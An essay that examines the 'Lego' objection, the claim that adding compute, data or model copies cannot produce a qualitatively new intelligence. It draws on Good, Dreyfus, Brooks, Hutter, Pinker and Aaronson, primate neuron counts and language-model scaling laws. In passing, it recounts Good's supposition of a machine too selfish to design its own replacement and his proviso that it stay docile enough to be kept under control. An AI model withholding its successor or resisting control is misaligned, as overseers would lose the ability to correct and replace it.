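# The "Lego" objection to the intelligence explosion: can more resources produce a new kind of capability?

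## The objection and the claim it is aimed at

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level. The standard argument for expecting one comes from the British statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Many people who build AI systems today take some version of this argument seriously, and think the rise could come from making AI systems bigger or from having AI do the work of improving AI.

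The "Lego" objection is a reason to doubt both. A child with ten thousand Lego bricks can build a bigger house than a child with a hundred, but neither child has an engine, and another ten thousand bricks won't change that. According to the objection, adding chips, data or copies of a model likewise gives more of what AI can already do, never a new kind of capability. The name is informal and belongs to no particular author, but the idea is old. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), published the same year as Good's paper.

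### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who designed it. It could therefore improve on their best machine, which is itself. The new machine would be a better designer again, and so on. (Good left the comparison with the human designers implicit.) He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, with human intelligence left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

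Anyone who grants that an ultraintelligent machine exists, as Good defines it, has nearly granted that it can improve on itself. But the definition doesn't explain how to get the first such machine, and it doesn't settle how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. When Good writes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he assumes the size and speed of these improvements without arguing for them.

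Good relied largely on size and money to produce the first ultraintelligent machine, and thought the best bet was a very large artificial neural network. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, it could probably be made ultraintelligent "at double the cost". Good (1962) had argued earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably buy the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would buy that of the baby Newton and better. Good also thought that if a machine was too selfish to design its own replacement, its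 owners could let it improve itself "by becoming larger".

A Lego objector would dispute these claims. Good offered little support for them, and raised the same worry in a note to the 1962 essay. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons might face "insuperable problems of organisation", just as firms and countries can grow too large. That would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are. Good preferred more ordinary explanations, such as that a bigger head would make a human top-heavy, and thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no such limit.

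Good had already used the word "explosion" in this sense in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). His predicted dates were wrong. In the 1962 essay he guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and in the 1965 paper he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not by the end of the century. These misses are evidence that Good misjudged the cost and difficulty, but they don't weaken the inference that a better designer would produce a better design.

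### Scaling and self-improvement

Scaling means improving a model by giving it more parameters (the numerical settings that fix how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another), more data to learn from, and more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run it). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, treats scaling as one of four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence, which it defines roughly as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The other paths are a change of paradigm, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. Because it is software, its owner can run as many copies as the available compute allows.

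Their estimate of the growth behind scaling multiplies three factors. Compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year, and spending on hardware by about 2.5. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to say that "effective compute" grows tenfold each year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

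The third factor, better algorithms, fits the Lego picture poorly. Money buys bricks and better chips make them cheaper, but a better algorithm puts the bricks together differently. Genewein and colleagues convert algorithmic improvement into compute because it has the same effect as buying more machines. It makes up nearly half of the total, counted in orders of magnitude. So much of what is called scaling already involves rearranging the bricks, mostly through many small changes rather than rare breakthroughs.

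In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, which then do the next round of improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) sets the threshold at a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and the company adds that "we are not there yet". Parts of the process already exist. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists cases in which AI found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code of new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, though people still chose most of the goals.

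The two routes reinforce each other. More compute allows more and better AI researchers, whose discoveries let each additional unit of compute achieve more. Genewein and colleagues point out that such a loop could in principle make growth faster than exponential, because growth would increase the growth rate itself. They also expect friction to slow this growth at some point, but say that nobody knows at what point.

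### The objection in four premises

Two terms keep the objection precise. A component is whatever developers add: computing power, data, parameters or copies of an agent. An arrangement is the way components work together. In a trained model that means the values of its parameters, its architecture (the plan by which its units connect) and its training method. The objection then runs:

1. What developers add is more of the same kind of component.
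2. Components do not arrange themselves.
3. Superintelligence needs a new arrangement, not only more components.
4. The system under improvement cannot find that arrangement.

Conclusion: adding resources, even in a loop, will not produce superintelligence.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If premise 1 is false, the new arrangement might arrive along with the additions, as better algorithms do. If premise 2 is false, it might form without anyone designing it. If premise 3 is false, no new arrangement is needed. The first three premises are enough against plain scaling. Premise 4 extends the objection to self-improvement. Good's argument in effect denies premise 4, because a machine that designs better than any human should find new arrangements.

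The conclusion also does not rule out human inventors finding the arrangement, so someone can accept every premise and still expect superintelligence one day, through an idea that no amount of spending would have produced.

Even some people who expect fast progress give premise 3 some weight. Anthropic sketches a future in which more compute and data cannot produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress then has to wait for a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer, the architecture behind all current frontier models. The company thinks this unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, "just a hunch" that so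 crude a strategy could not create superintelligence. "Hunch" is a fair description of premise 3 on its own. The premise needs an account of what the missing arrangement is, or at least of why the present one must stop producing progress.

### Too slow, or unable to think

People often confuse the Lego objection with the claim that progress will be too slow. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives a careful version of the slowness view. Williams is sceptical of three predictions: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly yield systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that the world will change radically very soon after. But Williams thinks the strongest arguments against these predictions challenge only their speed and scale, not their direction. Self-improvement may be slower than enthusiasts expect, and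 superintelligence may be weaker and more uneven.

A Lego objector disputes the direction of progress. Dreyfus made this distinction in 1965 by asking whether AI was moving along a continuum, like a body that needs more and more effort for each gain in speed as it approaches the speed of light, or facing a discontinuity, like a man climbing a tree to reach the moon. Another thousand years would take a slow process a good deal further but leave the climber at the top of the tree.

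Fast progress is evidence against a prediction of slow progress, but it does not by itself answer Dreyfus, because a man who climbs a tree quickly still cannot reach the moon that way. Slow progress does not settle the question either. In the preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger observed that Dreyfus took the field's agonisingly slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, while others could see it as normal for very hard problems.

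The Lego objection can also be confused with the view that machines cannot think at all. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine might duplicate everything a person does and still lack understanding or consciousness. In a passage that appears in the catalogue *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, David Chalmers sets these objections aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. If a machine designs better than every living engineer, the explosion can proceed whether or not the machine understands anything. This reply does not answer the Lego objection, which concerns what a system can do. The Lego objection also does not depend on anything special about living brains. Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, given components "sufficiently like those which make up a human being", though readers sometimes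 take him to deny machine intelligence outright.

### A tree, a hut and an aircraft

That last remark also shows where Dreyfus and the Lego objector differ. Dreyfus used the tree to answer two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had defined progress as displacement toward the ultimate goal. By this definition, he said, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. Getting higher does not show that the method can go all the way. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, made the same point against people awaiting the singularity, this time with a hill and the sky, and credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the fallacy. His argument is a good warning against reading too much into a trend line, but it gives no reason to think that any particular trend will end.

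Dreyfus looked for such a reason mainly in the components. In his 1965 paper, he argued that digital computers handle only discrete, unambiguous pieces of information, that they therefore could not translate natural language at all, and that progress there had to await "computers of an entirely different sort". This turned out to be wrong, since language models run on digital computers and translate very well. But they work differently from the programs Dreyfus was criticising, which searched through possibilities using rules that people had written. The same kind of component succeeded in a new arrangement. This counts against Dreyfus's version of the objection and supports premise 3 fairly well, although human researchers found the arrangement.

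The fable of the hut is closer to the Lego objection. In Mind Matters' *We Can't Build a Hut to the Moon*, the computer engineer Eric Holloway tells of a tribe who notice that standing on a hut brings them nearer to the moon, so they put everything they have into building a gigantic one. They run out of mud and rocks with the moon still out of reach, which adds the point that resources can run out before the method stops working. Holloway also proposes a mechanism, combinatorial explosion. Each extra character a chatbot writes multiplies the number of possible texts by at least 26, so he expects its coherence to fall exponentially with length.

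That prediction has fared badly. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 its models could do software tasks that take a person four minutes, and that two years later they could do tasks that take twelve hours. The mistake is to treat the number of possible texts as the difficulty of writing a good one, when neither a writer nor a language model considers every string of letters.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives the most developed of the moon stories in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020. He compares deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to the engine that first made powered flight possible. Aircraft kept improving and transformed war, trade and travel, but none will ever reach the moon, because that takes rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks can therefore accept almost any amount of economic impact from present methods and still deny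 that they lead to human-level intelligence. This puts him in a much stronger position than a sceptic who has to deny the impact.

Brooks notes that on a planet with Earth's density and twice its diameter, surface gravity would double, and chemical rockets probably could not lift people into orbit. He argues that nobody knows how large the corresponding barrier is for intelligence, so nobody can say how hard the missing invention will be. But not knowing this also makes it hard to be sure that an invention is missing. Brooks acknowledges that he held his beliefs before he thought of the analogy. One reader replied under the post that, unlike the empty space between the Earth and the moon, the gap between present AI and human-level AI is full of useful intermediate machines, and builders may learn something from each one about the next.

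All of these stories support premise 3, but none is evidence for or against premise 4. The objects in them, such as trees and aircraft, do no research into better designs. AI systems already do part of the research that goes into their successors, so comparisons with ladders, mud or wings cannot show whether such a system could find the arrangement it lacks.

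## What counts as a qualitative leap

According to premise 3, superintelligence needs a new arrangement of parts because it would differ in kind from today's AI. This is hard to test without a clear definition of "in kind". If two systems differ in kind whenever their parts are arranged differently, premise 3 is true by definition and can't be used to predict what a bigger system could do. If any new ability counts, a fast computer differs in kind from a slow one even when their parts are arranged the same way, so premise 3 is false. A useful definition has to fall between these two, and looking at the ways one mind can outdo another helps to find it.

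### Faster, more numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and becomes more capable by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, whether or not it is faster at the work they can do.

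A Lego objector can accept the first two forms, since better chips make a mind faster and more chips allow more copies of it. The dispute is about quality. Still, speed alone could make a large difference. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's calculation that a human mind running on a computer at a million times its normal speed could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

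In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computational resources. To show that a speed explosion need not make anyone more intelligent, he imagines software minds living in a simulated world. If someone speeds up the minds and their world together, the inhabitants think the same thoughts in the same order and notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra compute instead adds inhabitants, each one stays as intelligent as before. The larger society may invent more per year, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people who make a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

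Speeding up only the minds gives each one longer to think about everything it observes, which should improve its decisions until it has drawn all it can from the information available. So speed improves quality somewhat, and Hutter admits that the boundary between the two is hard to draw. But he thinks quality involves more than speed, since being faster is not what makes people more intelligent than dogs.

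### What any computer can do, given long enough

A well-known result in computer science seems to rule out qualitative differences between minds. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. If the brain's work is computation, as Hutter assumes, then an old laptop with enough extra memory could run any mind, very slowly. Two minds could then differ only in program, speed and memory. In the terms of the Lego objection, speed and memory come from the components, and the program is the arrangement.

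This universality argument seriously weakens Dreyfus's version of the objection, which held that some tasks had to wait for a different sort of computer. If thinking is computation, existing computers could in principle run any mind. They might lack the right program, or the speed and memory to run it usefully, but they would not have to be a different sort of computer.

Some people take the argument further and conclude that no mind can be better in kind than a human one. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) includes a fictional "General Intelligence Theorem", according to which any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. J. Storrs Hall defends a similar view in *Singularity, part 5*, an essay for the Foresight Institute. The scientific community can work through the steps of any computer program, so Hall expects a self-improving AI to be like a scientific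 community that runs faster. He rejects the view, which many people hold, that we will be to such an AI what dogs are to us, since no pack of dogs could be expected to discover the theory of relativity, however long they tried. He imagines a robot with 100,000 first-rate human minds in its head, running at a hundred times normal speed, and argues that it would understand nothing those people couldn't have understood "given enough centuries".

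Universality guarantees that someone working on paper could eventually reproduce another person's thought correctly, but the result would come too late to be useful. Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. Someone doing one calculation per second without stopping would need at least 30 million years to reproduce a single second of thought.

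Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that an intelligence explosion is likely, raises a further problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Some people try to learn linear algebra and never succeed. Yudkowsky imagines such a person, immortal and never bored, simulating the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person doing the simulation still wouldn't. Yudkowsky thinks an immortal mouse could pass the same test of universality, so passing it shows very little about what a mind can do. Hall's dog example is therefore a better guide to what minds can do in practice than his argument against it.

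Hall argues more persuasively that an AI should be compared with the whole scientific community, not one person. The community keeps improving its instruments and methods, so it can discover more even if its members get no smarter. Nobody knows whether there are important ideas that it could never discover in a practical amount of time. Yudkowsky concedes that people seem able to grasp every future technology they can now imagine. That is weak evidence, though, because people would struggle to imagine a technology they couldn't understand.

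When practical limits matter, adding components can sometimes change what a system can do without any new arrangement. Hutter gives the example of a very simple chess program that follows every possible line of play to the end of the game and picks the best move. On existing computers, it would never finish choosing its first move. With enough computing power, which Hutter thinks the matter in the universe might just provide, the same program would be unbeatable.

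Yudkowsky describes a less extravagant case, the pile of uranium and graphite bricks that physicists built in Chicago in 1942. Enrico Fermi had calculated that a chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Below that point the reaction dies away, and above it the reaction keeps growing until somebody stops it. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing from uranium to AI, but the pile is a counterexample to the general idea that more of the same bricks can never do anything new. The relevant difference from Lego is that uranium bricks, in the right layout, affect one another in a way that has a threshold.

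### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks there is no single scale of intelligence on which a leap could take place, with dogs below people and superintelligence above them. He gave his reasons in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A clever basketball strategy becomes stupid if the player wants to lose, or if the rules change. He argues that there are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that we should expect "just better and better gadgets" instead of a superintelligence.

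Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, but he offered an example. Suppose an AI says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If there were also equally fast versions of von Neumann and Jane Austen, with thousands of copies of each, anyone else would have little intellectual work left to lead.

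Pinker replied that Einstein's brilliance did not extend to many other areas. Einstein proposed a world government to bring about world peace, and Pinker argued that a faster Einstein would only have made such proposals sooner. Pinker also doubted that speed helps much with discovery, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of candidate theories, a blind searcher who works a thousand times faster can handle theories only about ten bits more complex. Progress depends on knowing which theories to try, and on experiments that faster thinking does not shorten.

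Aaronson answered that Pinker had switched examples. The imagined AI simulates Einstein, so it already has his talent for knowing where to look, and it is also faster. This seems right, but Pinker's argument still shows why speed would do little for a mind without that talent, and a Lego objector believes something close to this about today's AI.

The debate continued in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, after Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker himself defends *g*, the general factor that psychologists derive from intelligence tests. If some people have more *g* than others, a machine might have more than anyone. Pinker replied that *g* only describes differences among people. He likened it to an overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers may also tend to be better fencers, but this doesn't explain how bodies work or make a superathlete possible.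 He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which people can list but shouldn't expect to encounter in reality.

To Aaronson this sounded like a retreat. If people would recognise superintelligence when they saw it, he argued, the idea makes sense, and the remaining question is whether it is physically possible. He saw little reason to think the human brain is near the limit, since it had to fit through the birth canal, run on very little energy and be carried around, and evolution never selected it for number theory. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking what single power could let one device send messages, play music, keep accounts and do physics, all of which a general-purpose computer now does.

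Pinker's argument about gadgets has run into a similar problem since the debate. He wrote in 2022 that nobody was using the language model GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles and legal briefs, except as a stunt. People now use language models for all three, usually the same one. So one mechanism can serve many more goals than Pinker expected, although it doesn't follow that a single quantity called intelligence explains its success.

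In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) accept that a system can be general but deny that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. They argue that there are too many goals and environments to combine into one score without arbitrary choices. One set of weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another equally reasonable set would give it a very different number. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it mixes superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. We therefore can't infer from a ridiculous mistake that a system is unintelligent, or from a high IQ score that it has broad abilities. They also conclude that an intelligence explosion can't be graphed as exponential growth, because there is no single quantity to plot on the vertical axis.

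This is a good objection to many graphs, but it weakens Good's argument less than it might seem. The feedback he described only needs a machine that surpasses people at designing better machines. A strange intelligence that was excellent at AI research but very bad at counting the chairs in a photograph could still start the process. Two systems can also be compared without weighting the tasks when one matches or beats the other at every task, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will ever match or beat people at everything.

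The Lego objection has to change too. If there are no rungs, an objector can't say that today's AI sits on the wrong one, and must instead name an ability that more components won't supply. Pinker's view helps the objector do this, because if each ability rests on its own mechanism, each missing ability needs its own invention.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Almost everybody accepts that the step from ape minds to human minds was a qualitative leap. If it required a radically new arrangement of neurons, that would be good evidence for premise 3, but if it mostly required more neurons, that would be good evidence against the premise.

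The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a method of counting neurons that blends brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counts the cells in it. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) applied it to the brain of one adult male African elephant. The table compares their results with estimates for humans and apes. The apes' whole-brain figures come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, and their cortical figures come from Herculano-Houzel's comments on *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016).

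| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | 6–7 billion |
| Gorilla | about 33 billion | 9 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

These numbers are less certain than they look. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked whether anyone knows the human total, and Lent (2025) defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. The count for the cortex is even less certain. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, three studies of the human cortex found averages of roughly 10, 17 and 21 billion neurons, and individuals varied by a factor of two or more. At the lowest average, humans would have only slightly more cortical neurons than gorillas.

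The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person but does not do physics. This supports the Lego objection less than it seems to, because 97.5% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, where they may process signals from the trunk or from very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as ours but has only a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that cognitive ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex. That may be right, but they reached this conclusion partly after the fact. They had previously proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum best tracks cognitive ability, and the elephant has about three times as many of those as we do.

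The comparison with other primates is more informative, because their brains follow the same plan as ours. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) showed that brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons across different groups of mammals. Neurons are less densely packed in larger rodent brains, whereas they stay densely packed in larger primate brains. A capuchin monkey with a 52-gram brain has a far wider range of behaviour than a capybara, a giant rodent with a 75-gram brain. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016) found that the prefrontal region, which many people consider the special human part, holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates.

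On this view, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain that happens to be the largest. Reaching that size may not have required much redesign. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation, which prolonged growth before birth, could account for part of the increase in size.

This is the best biological evidence against premise 3. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, on much the same plan, yet chimpanzees use sticks as tools and humans have gone to the moon. But two brains with the same number of neurons could be wired very differently. The proportions are also in dispute. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites older figures by which the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and only 17% of the chimpanzee's, along with a study that found selective growth in areas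 that combine information from different senses and systems. A region can take up more space without holding a larger share of the neurons, so these findings don't flatly contradict Gabi and colleagues, but they suggest that more than size changed.

### What the growth of the brain shows

Yudkowsky believes that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the brain's algorithms, or how it is arranged. The size of an organ can change quickly when evolution favours it. He argues that if a fourfold enlargement of the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to make a human, humans would probably have evolved much faster.

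This argument assumes that bigger heads had few drawbacks. Yudkowsky himself points out that they make childbirth difficult, and brains use a great deal of energy, so size might have increased slowly for those reasons. He has a better argument about how size and wiring are related. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation improves its wiring so that it can do the same thinking with 19%. If further thinking were of little use, or extra neurons added little to it, evolution would favor a smaller brain that used less energy. Brains instead grew over the course of human evolution, so at least some improvements in wiring must have made additional neurons more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox: when lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

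The effect can also run the other way, since a better algorithm helps more in a larger brain. Premise 3 therefore looks too simple, because it treats components and arrangement as alternatives. In the one case where we know a leap happened, each probably made the other more useful. Yudkowsky also allows that an AI design might take off simply because somebody ran it on vastly more hardware, though he sees no way to estimate the probability.

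The evidence does set one rough limit, since it shows that large gains in ability don't always need enormous increases in hardware. The path from *Australopithecus* to modern humans didn't require a hundredfold increase in brain size, even though the brain had to accommodate millions of years of improvements to its algorithms. Von Neumann's brain, as far as anyone can tell, wasn't twice the normal size. But as Yudkowsky acknowledges, this evidence doesn't show what a larger brain with the same algorithms could do, because evolution changed brain size and algorithms together.

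### How much of the leap was culture

Another reply to the argument from brains is that it overstates how much of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from the brain itself. Reaching the moon took the combined work of many people. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees, talk to one another, and write down what they learn. If most of our advantage comes from accumulated knowledge, a single human brain may be only modestly better than a single chimpanzee brain.

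Yudkowsky sets out this reply in detail but rejects it. In its strongest form, the reply is that learning to accumulate knowledge was a threshold that a species can cross only once, so an AI with a better brain than ours would have no comparable gain ahead of it. He answers that culture depends on brains that can use it. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly to one another, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also doubts that people have gained all they can from sharing knowledge. AI systems might copy whole skills from one to another, so humanity could be 1% of the way past the threshold rather than 99%.

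A defender of the cultural explanation can reply that going from no accumulated knowledge to a little could bring a much larger gain than going from a little to a lot. Against this, Yudkowsky mentions the printing press. It only improved the sharing of knowledge, yet the industrial revolution that followed seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing did. This is suggestive, but many other things changed in the same centuries.

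It may be impossible to separate what individual intelligence and society each contributed to human abilities. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a response to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argues that the two developed together, because people became individually intelligent through the need to model one another in order to plan together. Bostrom's short 2009 essay of the same name gives the brain primary credit because it made complex societies and their accumulated advances possible. Chimpanzees offer some support for this view, since they can't learn algebra from our schools and libraries, whereas most human children can learn at least some. But civilisation has become far more capable since the eleventh century, even though human brains have probably changed little.

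The cultural explanation both supports and weakens the Lego objection. It gives a reason to doubt that a bigger brain would bring another leap. But it also attributes much of the greatest leap we know of to large numbers of similar minds finding better ways to share what they learned, while their brains stayed roughly the same.

### A practical test

As a working definition that fits all these cases, a qualitative leap is a gain that lets a system do what the earlier system could not do with any practical amount of time or number of copies. The definition leaves out the source of the gain because including it would make premise 3 true or false by definition.

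To apply it, a tester picks a task with a checkable result, such as proving a particular theorem, and sets a generous but affordable budget. The earlier system gets as many copies and attempts as that budget will buy, organised in a sensible way. If it succeeds, the later system's advantage on that task is only speed, cost or convenience. If it fails, the tester looks at how its success rate changes with the budget. A steady climb suggests that a somewhat larger budget would be enough. If the rate stays at zero as the budget grows a thousandfold, that suggests a leap but can't prove one, since a thousand independent failures are compatible with a success rate of about three in a thousand.

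The gap between dogs and relativity clearly counts as a qualitative leap, because more dogs or more years wouldn't get dogs to relativity. A difference in speed can count too. A mind running a million times faster than ours could finish ten thousand years of thinking in under four days. If each step depended on the one before, no number of ordinary people could do the same work in a lifetime. For anyone who needs the result, this difference is as real as any other, even if some may feel it is only more of the same.

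Whether a difference counts as a qualitative leap depends on the task and the budget, so the judgment doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. The same test allows a fair comparison between AI models that share a design and differ only in size, a comparison that evolution doesn't provide. Abilities found only in the larger models, which researchers call emergent abilities, are natural candidates for a leap, provided that the smaller models still lack them when given a generous budget.

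The test should also be limited to what a system can do itself, because otherwise a system might pass by building a better one to do the task. *Superintelligence 5* describes Bostrom's distinction between this direct reach and indirect reach, which includes what a system could do through the systems it creates. Bostrom thought that the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually produce the others. Under this rule, if the earlier system can build the later one, the gain is still a leap, and premise 4 is false.

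## Adding compute and data to one model

Developers make a bigger language model by building a new network, setting its parameters to random numbers and training it, not by adding parameters to a finished model. Before training, the network already has all its parameters, but it produces gibberish. Training changes only the values of those parameters, not how many there are, and afterwards the network can translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry.

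In the first and longest stage, pre-training, a program feeds the network some text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program then works out, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the actual next token more probable. It moves every parameter slightly in the better direction and repeats the process with more text. Researchers call this gradient descent. Nobody writes rules of grammar into the program or chooses which parameters should handle grammar.

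Premise 2, that components do not arrange themselves, is still strictly true, because the training program arranges them. But developers who buy more training compute are buying more of this arranging. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) uses the common approximation of six calculations per parameter per token. The paper's model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, nearly all of them spent on finding better values for the parameters. Compute is therefore more like a builder's hours of work than a pile of bricks, and premise 1 is wrong because it counts compute as bricks.

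A Lego objector can reply that people still chose the architecture, the data and the training method, and that gradient descent changes none of these. That is right, and the objection has to rest on it. But some of these choices get easier as models grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, the settings that people fix before training, such as the size of each training step. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings came close to the best achievable result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. These models are tiny by current standards, but within that range good settings became easier to find as the researchers added parameters.

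### What the scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the best-known one to more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

L is the average error, or loss. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The term A/N<sup>a</sup> is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D<sup>b</sup> is the extra error from limited training. The researchers estimated the constants from their results as E = 1.69, A =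 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

With these values, ten times as many parameters cut the second term by slightly more than half, and ten times as much data cuts the third by slightly less than half. Each further tenfold increase therefore gives a smaller absolute improvement, and no amount of either reduces E.

The formula can also be used to compare ways of dividing a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, using about the same compute as Chinchilla. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla 1.94. Gopher was therefore about as uncertain as someone choosing among 7.3 equally likely tokens, and Chinchilla among 6.9, while a perfect predictor would be choosing among 5.4. Despite this small difference in loss, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam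 in 57 subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. Developers had been using too many parameters and too little data for their compute budgets. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and Gopher had used only one or two tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 became a rule of thumb.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on models that used much more compute than those it was fitted to, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. So extending the curve a long way is risky, even for predicting the loss.

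A bigger limitation for the Lego objection is that L is an average over all kinds of text. The formula can predict that a larger model will predict text better, but not which abilities it will gain as a result. Even GPT-1 was better than people at guessing the next word, as the AI researcher Joar Skalse points out in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, but it was far worse than a person at answering questions. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 tasks on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, performance jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse.

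Models that learn from the same data and reach the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when they differ in size or architecture. A developer can use this to infer one existing model's abilities from another's, but not to list what a model will be able to do at a loss that nobody has reached yet.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of emergent abilities, meaning tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, mostly three-digit addition and subtraction, until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than random guessing.

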